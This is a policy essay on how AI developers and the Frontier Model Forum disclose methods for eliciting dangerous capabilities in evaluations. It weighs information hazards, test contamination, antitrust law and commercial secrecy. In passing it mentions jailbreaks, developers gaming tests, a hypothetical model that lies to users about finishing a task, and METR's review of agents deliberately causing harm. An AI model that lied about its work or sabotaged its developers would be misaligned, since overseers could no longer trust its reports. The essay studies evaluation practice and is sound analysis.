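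The Forum called the tiers preliminary and said it aimed to refine them. By September 2026 it had not listed a revised version, and its July 2026 brief on multilingual tests still linked to the original.

### Where elicitation belongs

In its March 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls elicitation "model enhancement" and gives scaffolding and extra training as examples. It recognises that details of these methods help readers interpret a model's score and help other researchers reproduce it. It still puts the details in the trusted-network tier, because publishing them could draw malicious actors' attention to dangerous capabilities and help those actors misuse models.

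According to a footnote, many of the experts the Forum consulted thought companies should disclose elicitation publicly, but "there was not sufficient consensus" to put it in the public tier. The Forum doesn't report how many experts took each side or what the opponents argued. Since the tiers are precautionary, disagreement was enough to keep elicitation out of public reports.

The same footnote offers a compromise in which a company might publish an estimate of its effort, such as the number of hours spent, or general principles, such as the use of tools. But the brief's summary table puts "High-Level Model Enhancements" in the trusted-network tier, while the main text puts "Details of Model Enhancements" there. A company that relied on the table might therefore withhold even a general description, although the footnote would allow it to publish quite a useful one.

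For Heron 3, a general description might be "Two people spent 600 hours on elicitation, and the model could use software to check its answers against photographs." Outsiders couldn't repeat the work from this, but they would know that the company had made a serious effort. If the company had instead written that one person spent four hours, outsiders would have reason to doubt a low score.

The Forum cites proprietary concerns as well as hazard as reasons for secrecy. It says in-depth methods may include material that is too sensitive or too "proprietary" to publish, and gives custom-made benchmarks as an example of proprietary material. It also cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private. The passage on elicitation mentions only misuse and attention, so the brief doesn't show whether some members also wanted to protect elicitation methods from competitors.

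### Three kinds of harm

Publishing details of a test could help an attacker, draw attention to a danger or spoil the test. Each risk is a reason to withhold different details.

Some information would directly help an attacker. A test question might contain a rare piece of laboratory knowledge, and a working jailbreak might get a model to supply more. Companies can reduce this risk by removing the dangerous part or restricting who sees it. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out in July 2026 that preventing leaks becomes harder when a company translates its tests, because translators, translation software and the platforms where people grade answers each add a way for information to leak. US export controls may also limit who can handle the questions, so a company might need legal advice before asking a virologist in another country to check a translation.

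An *attention hazard* can arise without any technical detail. If a museum announces that it fears the theft of one obscure coin, thieves who had never heard of the coin may go looking for it. Similarly, a report that a model is unusually good at one step in making a weapon could give someone an idea, even if it doesn't explain the step. Removing a few words doesn't help much, because the finding itself creates the hazard.

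Finally, publication can spoil a test, as the Frontier Model Forum discussed in the disclosure advice of its July 2024 brief. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. Knowing more about a test's design also makes it easier for a developer to game it. Both problems can affect tests on any subject, including those with no dangerous content.

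The 2024 brief recommends publishing some of the prompts or data and withholding the rest. Suppose a company has 200 questions and publishes 40 chosen at random. Outside experts can judge whether the 40 measure a relevant skill. If a later model scores 90% on those and 65% on the other 160, the company has good reason to suspect that the published questions were in the model's training data.

This works less well for biological weapons, because the company has to publish the harmless questions instead of a random sample, and the harmless ones may also be the easiest. A later model might then do better on them than on the unpublished questions without having memorised anything, and outside experts would have a poor sample for judging the rest. Companies can at least replace questions regularly, as the Forum recommended in 2026. It also warned that translating an old test doesn't make it new.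 A model may do well on the translation because the English version has leaked into its training data.

These harms give a company little reason to hide its statistical methods. Knowing that testers used a 95% confidence interval, or stopped after three failed attempts, doesn't help anyone grow a virus or memorise the answers. Token limits and hours of work are slightly more sensitive. If a company reports that it got dangerous help from a model in an afternoon, an attacker learns that the task takes little time. But that risk comes from attaching the number to a dangerous result, and a general guide could use an invented example.

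### Checking the explanation

If information hazards were the main reason for the missing detail, the Forum's guidance should be vague about dangerous biology and more precise about harmless matters. Its papers are vague about dangerous biology. For example, the Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents might recreate restricted biological tools from published papers, or restore abilities that a tool's developers had deliberately removed. It described both in general terms and gave no method for either.

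The Frontier Model Forum has also been precise about a subject that poses little danger. *Measuring Training Compute*, its May 2024 brief, explains how to count the operations used to train a model. It recommends that developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and exclude discarded versions of the model. Developers may use approximations that change the total by less than 5%. For a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, they could leave out up to about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the Forum suggests reporting only the best in each fixed period, such as six months.

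This shows that competitors can agree on exact rules, or at least that the four companies then in the Forum could. It is only modest evidence that they are vague elsewhere because the information is hazardous, since operations are much easier to count than dangerous capabilities are to measure. Policymakers were also already proposing rules based on training compute, so the companies had a practical reason to want a common method.

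The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report on capability assessments, published five weeks after the brief on reporting tiers, is a better test of whether hazard explains the missing detail, because it covers harmless and hazardous aspects of the same work. The Forum says results may include error margins or confidence intervals but doesn't suggest a confidence level. It advises "reasonable time allowances" for the people whose scores serve as a comparison but gives no example in hours. It also doesn't specify a stopping rule or a number of attempts.

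The Forum had just put methods of analysis in the public tier for most biological tests, and had suggested that companies might publish their hours of elicitation. The tiers apply to reports on particular tests, so they didn't oblige the Forum to include numbers in a general guide. But it is hard to believe that the Forum left the numbers out because they were dangerous, given those tiers and the fact that it gave no settings even for a harmless public benchmark such as SWE-bench.

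The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report on cyberattacks leaves out the same settings but names tools that testers give to models, including pwntools, a toolkit for writing code that exploits software flaws. Knowing a token limit would be less useful to an attacker than knowing about these tools. The Forum also acknowledges that developers' results on hacking exercises are hard to compare because their elicitation methods aren't standardised.

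Members have also withheld details that the Forum considers safe to publish. The March 2025 brief recommends publishing one redacted question from each benchmark. But the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined, which came out within the next three and a half months, were weak on such examples. The companies may have had little time to adopt the advice, or may have judged that redaction wouldn't make their questions safe.

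Information hazards therefore explain missing pathogens, laboratory steps and jailbreaks much better than they explain missing sample sizes and stopping rules.

### A biology trial that the Forum helped fund

The Forum has also supported research that disclosed more than its brief recommends. In the brief, it says that in-depth methods for uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Three months later, it announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it was funding a large uplift study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

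*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods in detail alongside its results. In the study, 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks, which included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

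The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant. This result alone might suggest that the models didn't help.

The published details show why that would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and had calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74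 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

Readers can also judge how well the study elicited the models' capabilities, because the researchers report that participants had only four hours of training in how to use models and that 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The researchers accept that more proficient novices might have done better, and they warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

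An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, including one representative of the Forum, assessed the risks of publishing the study and approved it. The fairly reassuring result may have made the decision easier, and there is no way to know whether the board would have released the same details if the models had tripled the success rate. But the decision shows that experts can review a particular study and choose to publish its methods, even when the default is to restrict them.

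### Precaution and outside checking

The case for caution about biology is strong because a company can't withdraw a detail that proves dangerous, but can publish a withheld one later if it proves harmless. A token limit may also be harmless by itself, but combined with a list of tools and a description of the extra training, it might give an attacker most of a working recipe.

A mistake could also have severe consequences. SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risks are harder to observe and measure than cyber risks, and that they favour attackers and can reproduce themselves. A software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a vaccine usually takes much longer to develop.

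An attacker could also try a recipe on an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and modify. The original model's safeguards would not apply there, and no company could block the attacker's account. This is a good reason to withhold new methods of extra training, but a weaker reason to withhold common prompting techniques, which attackers can already find in public research.

The case for disclosure is that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Under UK AISI's published principles, evaluators should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. This matters most when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability (an *inability claim*).

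If Heron 3's developer had stopped after its first test with ordinary prompts, it could have announced that the model lacked expert laboratory skill and released it without special safeguards. Outsiders who saw only the score couldn't have known how little effort had gone into getting it.

A company that wrongly concludes its model is dangerous spends money on safeguards it didn't need, but one that wrongly concludes its model is safe may release a dangerous model without protection. Companies also have a commercial interest in concluding that their models are safe, so outsiders have more reason to check that conclusion.

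The Frontier Model Forum reports a similar argument in its March 2025 brief. Some experts want more transparency about every category of information when a company claims that its model can't do a dangerous task. They argue that the details should be less hazardous if the claim is true, and that outsiders need them to review it. The Forum doesn't adopt this as a recommendation, so elicitation details stay in the trusted-network tier by default, even when a company claims its model is safe.

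The details are less hazardous, as the experts argue, only if the company's safety claim is true, and they are published to test that claim. Even then, a recipe that fails on Heron 3 might succeed on Heron 4. A company could reduce both risks by publishing its hours of work, number of attempts, token limit and stopping rule, while showing the prompts and training data only to independent assessors. The Frontier Model Forum agrees in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its report on testing by outside organisations, that such assessments may help confirm a company's safety claims.

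Deciding before a test which settings to publish would help. If a company normally publishes its token limits but omits one, readers may guess that the result was alarming, and the omission could create an attention hazard. Always publishing the same harmless settings would avoid this signal.

The Forum lists the kinds of people and organisations that may belong to the trusted networks, but does not say how a researcher can qualify or who decides. A company could therefore exclude its most persistent critics and still follow the brief. Because the list includes other AI developers, it could also share its elicitation methods with direct competitors while refusing them to an independent scientist who doubted its results.

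## Antitrust law as a reason for caution

The Forum's trusted-network tier for elicitation details includes other AI developers, many of which compete for the same customers. A company may therefore need approval from its lawyers, as well as its biologists, before it sends its methods to a rival. Breaking US antitrust law can lead to criminal charges, and customers who win a lawsuit recover three times their losses. If subscribers proved that an illegal agreement between two companies had cost them $50 million, the companies would owe $150 million plus legal fees, and a court could make either one pay the whole sum.

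### How courts treat exchanges between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

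In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Companies can break section 1 without agreeing on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. Together they supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. They hadn't promised to keep to those prices, but the Supreme Court still ruled against them. The boxes were nearly identical and a few large firms dominated the market, so a company that knew its rival's price could match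 it instead of undercutting it.

The Court was less suspicious nine years later in *United States v. United States Gypsum*, a case about plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check prices. It said that such exchanges can sometimes make a market more competitive, and that the effect depends mainly on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed an Exxon employee to proceed with a claim that 14 oil companies had held down pay by exchanging salary data. The court considered how current and specific the data were, and whether the companies had made them public. A private list of what each company will pay a junior geologist next year could help employers coordinate far more than a five-year-old industry average, because each would know how little it could offer without being outbid. If the companies published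 the list, the geologists could at least use it to bargain.

The number of competitors matters because five companies can follow one another's moves more easily than fifty can. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs". A common measure of concentration adds the squares of each company's percentage market share. Five equal companies would score 5 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 2,000, and five unequal ones would score higher. Under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

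The official saw no problem with concentration, and in August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought competition among model developers looked healthy. He pointed to their near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But a court might still worry about what such companies tell each other, since a small group of fierce competitors has a lot to gain from competing less.

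### Four things a company might share

Suppose the invented company behind the Heron models is considering three messages to other Forum members and one joint commitment. These are judgements from the general doctrine, since no court has ruled on exchanges like these:

| Proposal | Current? | Specific to one company? | Private? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2's benchmark score from last year | No | Yes | Yes, but rivals can test the model themselves | Low |
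| The elicitation method for Heron 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Heron 4's release date and abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| A joint minimum for elicitation effort | Not an exchange of data | No | Depends on the companies | Depends on how it affects releases and costs |

Heron 2's old score is safe to share because rivals can buy access to the model and run the benchmarks themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published their findings, so the exchange was about as safe as one between competitors can be.

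The elicitation method is current, detailed and secret, and a court considers those features when deciding whether information would help companies compete less. But a rival couldn't use software that checks a model's answers against photographs to learn what Heron 3 will cost or when Heron 4 will arrive. The software may even help the rival build a better product, which is good for customers. The company should still remove anything that reveals its plans. If all six members came to expect free copies of each other's methods, they might invest less in finding new ones, and someone could argue that this harmed competition.

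Sharing Heron 4's release date carries much more legal risk. A rival that expects Heron 4 in February may plan to cut its own price before then. If it learns that Heron 4 won't be ready until June, it can keep the higher price for four more months. Heron 4's developer may have a good safety reason to describe the model's abilities, since other developers might want to prepare for them. It can reduce the legal risk by leaving out the date and describing only the dangerous ability, but rivals may still infer from the warning what its next product will do. Lawfare also expects greater legal uncertainty when collaboration requires access to unreleased models and proprietary safety research.

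This matters for the Forum's agreement, which covers capabilities of concern. A warning about a dangerous model is most useful before the model is released, but that is also when the warning is most likely to contain sensitive product information.

A joint minimum for elicitation needs a different analysis because the companies would be agreeing on what to do. If all six promised five attempts at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks, the cost of about $3,550 per model would be too small to affect prices. But if they promised at least eight weeks of elicitation before every release, customers might wait longer for better models. A smaller company might also struggle if its customers began to insist on the same eight weeks.

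The companies couldn't defend the delay just by arguing that it made the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. The AI companies would have a better defence if they could show that the minimum helped competition, for instance by letting customers compare test results.

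Publishing a method carries much less risk than making any of these arrangements privately, because customers, researchers and smaller developers learn as much as the six members do. The Forum could have given an example such as "ten attempts per task" without any member promising to make ten. A cautious lawyer might still worry that readers would mistake an example from six competitors for a shared commitment, which may be one reason the Forum often reminds developers that they can adapt its advice. But the Forum published exact rules for counting training computation in 2024 and a scoring scheme for jailbreaks in 2026, so antitrust law evidently doesn't stop it from publishing precise technical methods.

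Antitrust law therefore gives the Forum little reason to leave example settings out of its public guidance. It gives members a much stronger reason to avoid a binding minimum, or to say little to each other about unreleased models.

### The loss of official guidance

Companies lost some of the guidance they had used to decide what they could share when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew a set of health-care policies in 2023. Firms in other industries had also relied on these policies. Under them, the agencies would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old and at least five firms contributed to each published figure. No firm's data could make up more than 25% of a figure, and the published figures could not let readers identify any firm's data.

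In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they considered the guidelines no longer reliable for modern markets. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the guidelines had included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. One covered groups with a combined market share of no more than 20%, which the Forum's members would almost certainly exceed. Another covered joint research if at least three comparable efforts remained outside the group. The Forum's members might have qualified for the second, but perhaps only if the agencies counted Chinese developers among those efforts.

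The health-care policies wouldn't have protected a named company's test results either, because they required anonymous averages. The Forum's members therefore lost some general reassurance through the withdrawals, but probably few clear protections.

Ferguson complained that the 2024 withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark" (Berger, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*). In February 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked for comments on new guidance, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In August, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) pointed out that they had issued nothing on sharing information about AI security risks.

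Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In a 2014 statement that Just Security quotes, the agencies assured companies that antitrust law didn't bar them from exchanging information about cyber threats for legitimate reasons. They reasoned that technical details such as malware signatures are very different from prices or business plans. This reasoning applies well to jailbreaks, but less clearly to elicitation methods, since a company can also use those to improve a product.

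An agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress therefore went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain cyber threat information for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency. A draft bill backed by Representative Lori Trahan would extend the Act through the 2035 financial year. Just Security considers the Act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the new risks from AI, so renewal alone might not settle AI companies' legal position.

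Partners in a research venture can get some protection by notifying the agencies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, this would reduce the bill from $150 million to $50 million. Organisations that develop standards can get similar protection, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part in those organisations.

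Just Security argues that notification rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers need to share quickly and without formal contracts. It also objects to *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan, because these often take months. Both objections make sense for an engineer who has just discovered a jailbreak, but they are weaker for a standing arrangement to exchange test methods, since the Forum's members had already spent about a year negotiating a written agreement.

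The European Union takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies should consider the structure of the market and how recent, detailed and public the information they exchange is. Exchanging future prices, or future product features that matter to consumers, can be illegal even without proof of harm. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission accepted some other technical cooperation between the companies, such as a common design for a tank opening. By the same logic, a shared minimum for elicitation would be much riskier legally if companies also agreed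 not to exceed it. The Commission's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The proposal to slow development

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about whether AI companies could agree to slow down. Such an agreement is much harder to defend legally than sharing test methods, because it may delay better products for customers. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Just Security notes that courts could see even a joint limit on early access to new models as a restriction of output, which may be illegal per se.

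*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. Amodei thought that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

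On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

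The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. It cites the call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

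The case is a warning that publication doesn't always protect companies. An executive who announces "we would slow down if our rivals did" may be inviting rivals to respond, whereas a company that publishes "we gave the model eight attempts" isn't asking anyone to change a release date. The plaintiffs didn't sue the Forum, and the agreement they allege concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of test results. But lawyers at member companies may become more cautious about all safety talks, especially now that the plaintiffs have cited a public request for legal permission as evidence of guilt.

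The Trump administration was unsympathetic to the waiver. In September, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption to let them agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the administration dismissed the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning an attempt by large companies to protect themselves from competitors.

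The administration has been more supportive of sharing information about threats. Just Security reports that in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which has separate rules for threat sharing and slowdowns.

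Companies could exchange "information or assistance" about listed AI risks if they acted in good faith and only for a security purpose. "Assistance" covers software, data and staff. The risks include help with CBRN or offensive cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Permitted purposes include testing and evaluating those risks.

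This is broad enough to cover most of what the Forum's guidance leaves out. The company behind Heron 3 could send a rival its checking software, its token limit and its 4,000 training examples as part of a test for biological weapons risks. The Forum's public description of its own agreement doesn't make clear whether members can send these things.

The bill would also allow companies to agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce the same risks. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not know why a product was late. An agreement to share elicitation methods wouldn't need notice.

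If a competitor or customer sued, the company would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption. The "exclusive purpose" requirement allows no more than an insubstantial part of an action to serve other ends. Sharing elicitation methods might not meet this requirement, because the methods can also improve a commercial product. The recipient would need reasonable internal controls, such as keeping a method away from its product engineers, to limit other uses.

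The information-sharing exemption wouldn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or exchanges of price or cost information. The restriction on cost information might affect some test reports. A company could probably report what an elicitation run would cost at its model's public price, but giving rivals its internal computing costs would be much riskier. The Attorney General could also seek a court order to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the listed risks, even if the companies had meant well.

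*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the Forum among the bodies through which companies could share information, though the bill itself doesn't name the Forum. Google is the only Forum member on the office's list of the bill's supporters.

Congress had considered similar language before. Representative Bob Latta submitted an amendment in June that also required companies to prove good faith (House Rules Committee, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The standalone bill went to the judiciary committees in both chambers, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* and *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

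### Exemption, guidance or existing law

Supporters of the bill argue that vague law makes lawyers refuse harmless requests. A Just Security article reports that, off the record, employees at leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration. Its writers helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, so they have an interest in this explanation. They also accept that competition and personal rivalries may limit what companies share.

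Others think antitrust law already lets companies coordinate enough on AI safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested issuing business review letters promptly, but warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so experts who opposed an exemption for that might be less concerned about exchanging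 test methods.

Some critics think the companies have another motive. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout groups the exemption request with demands for a special AI regulator and for federal law to override state laws. She argues that all of them would free the industry from ordinary law.

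The companies may face some legal danger even if they are exaggerating it. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, who supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passed the bill and members still shared few elicitation methods, that would be good evidence that antitrust law hadn't been the main obstacle.

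### The Forum and the enforcers

The Forum says its sharing system complies with antitrust law, and it hasn't publicly asked for an exemption. In June 2026, Meserole asked for guidance on antitrust and for clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give the government.

In remarks to Congress quoted by Just Security, Meserole said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. This suggests that legal caution limits what members say to each other. It is also consistent with Bloomberg Law's April report that three of them were sharing information to detect distillation. They could compare suspicious accounts without agreeing on how to respond. An agreement to refuse service to certain customers, for example, might look like a boycott.

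There is no public sign that an enforcer has objected to the Forum's agreement or to an exchange of test methods. In 2024, the FTC's then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*, but she was speaking about technology companies in general. In September 2026, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, Law360 reported. The Forum's members could give enforcers a specific case to consider by asking the Justice Department to review a plan to exchange elicitation methods for models already on the market. The plan would include no prices, release dates or commitments.

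## Commercial secrecy and drafting by consensus

Even if the Justice Department approved a plan to exchange elicitation methods, the company behind Heron 3 might refuse to take part, because the methods that raised its model's score on a laboratory test could also help it sell a laboratory assistant. If the company wanted to publish them through the Forum, five other companies would have to accept the text.

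### What an elicitation method is worth

The prompts, tools, computation and further training that testers use to raise a model's score can also make it more useful to customers. The Forum's advice that testers work closely with the teams that do a model's final training makes sense partly for this reason.

*Reinforcement learning* serves both purposes. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After *pretraining*, the first stage of training, they were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

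According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining results differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. A rival that learned how OpenAI did this would have known most of what improved OpenAI's products.

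The Forum suggests giving test versions of a model extra training in the capability of concern, and a safety team can use reinforcement learning for this too. Heron 3's testers might build a grader that scores its diagnoses of failed experiments. The product team could then use the same grader to train the version that pharmaceutical companies pay for. The OpenAI comparison concerns ordinary model development, so it shows that the technique is valuable but doesn't show that any company has moved a training method from a test of weapons-related capabilities into a product.

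Some parts of a recipe are worth much more than others. For Heron 3, a reasonable guess would be:

| Part of the recipe | Use in a product | What a rival would gain from the details |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Better instructions for the laboratory assistant | A little, since many good prompting techniques are already public |
| Software that checks answers against photographs | A feature customers would pay for | Several months of engineering |
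| Limit of eight million tokens per question | A slower, more expensive mode for hard problems | Almost nothing, since a rival can raise its own limit |
| 4,000 worked examples | Training data for the assistant | Years of specialist work |

If a specialist needs three hours to write each example and charges $100 an hour, the set took 12,000 hours and cost $1.2 million. The company has an obvious reason to keep the set private, but almost no commercial reason to hide the token limit.

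### What secrecy predicts

If companies omit elicitation details from the Forum's guidance to protect their products, they would presumably omit the same details from their own reports, since rivals can read both. In spring 2025, none of the three members' reports that Reed and colleagues scored gave enough detail to earn credit for elicitation. But in September 2026, Anthropic published the number of attempts, token limits and tools for two biology tests, while the Forum's papers that year gave no comparable settings. The members' own reports therefore only partly match the Forum's papers in what they omit.

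If companies are protecting commercial secrets, they should also mostly withhold methods that improve products. Anthropic's choices fit this fairly well, since it published the settings that are of little use to a rival and withheld the prompts. But a company worried about biological weapons might make the same choices. Tests of ordinary programming would separate the two explanations better, because concern about biological weapons couldn't explain a missing prompt there. Reed and colleagues scored only chemical and biological benchmarks, so their results can't show whether members disclose more about harmless tests.

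Many of the other omissions have little to do with products. Knowing a developer's sample sizes or stopping rules, for example, would not help a rival build a better chatbot.

A company guarding its methods would probably be reluctant to share them even in confidence, because rivals could use them without making them public. The Forum's accounts of its private agreement don't mention elicitation methods. Members may still have shared some, but there is no public evidence either way.

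Companies have been more open with METR, an evaluator that sells no competing model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' written reasoning. It also reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

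So four of the Forum's six members were willing to show an outsider sensitive material. One would expect this if competition were the main difficulty, but METR was assessing the risk from agents, not passing elicitation methods between companies. A company's willingness to show METR a model's reasoning is weak evidence of whether it would show Google a training method.

### The debate over unpublished safety research

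People who work on AI safety have argued online about the research that companies never publish. One writer argued in a post that the Forum exists partly to solve this problem, and urged readers to support it.

A commenter was unconvinced, arguing that industry bodies range from public relations exercises to powerful, independent organisations, and that knowing one exists doesn't show which kind it is. The commenter asked how many full-time staff the Forum has, how many employees at member companies work on Forum business, what its budget is, who sits on its board and what its workshops have achieved. The writer conceded the point, having relied mostly on the Forum's own descriptions, and could not check how an agreement is enforced when its text is secret. But the writer still thought the Forum could be useful, because a company that would not publish a finding might send it to five other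 companies if its legal and communications staff were less worried about bad publicity.

The Forum's annual report answers the questions about its budget and board, but its effect on what companies share is still unknown.

The argument for a private channel is also stronger for some research than for others. If a company finds that its model sometimes lies to users about whether it has finished a task, publishing the finding would embarrass the company, while a private warning might help rivals fix the same fault with little harm to anyone. Publishing Heron 3's training examples would cause little embarrassment, and the main concern is that rivals would see them. A channel made up entirely of competitors would keep the examples from the public but still share them with everyone who could profit from them.

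### METR's redacted assessment

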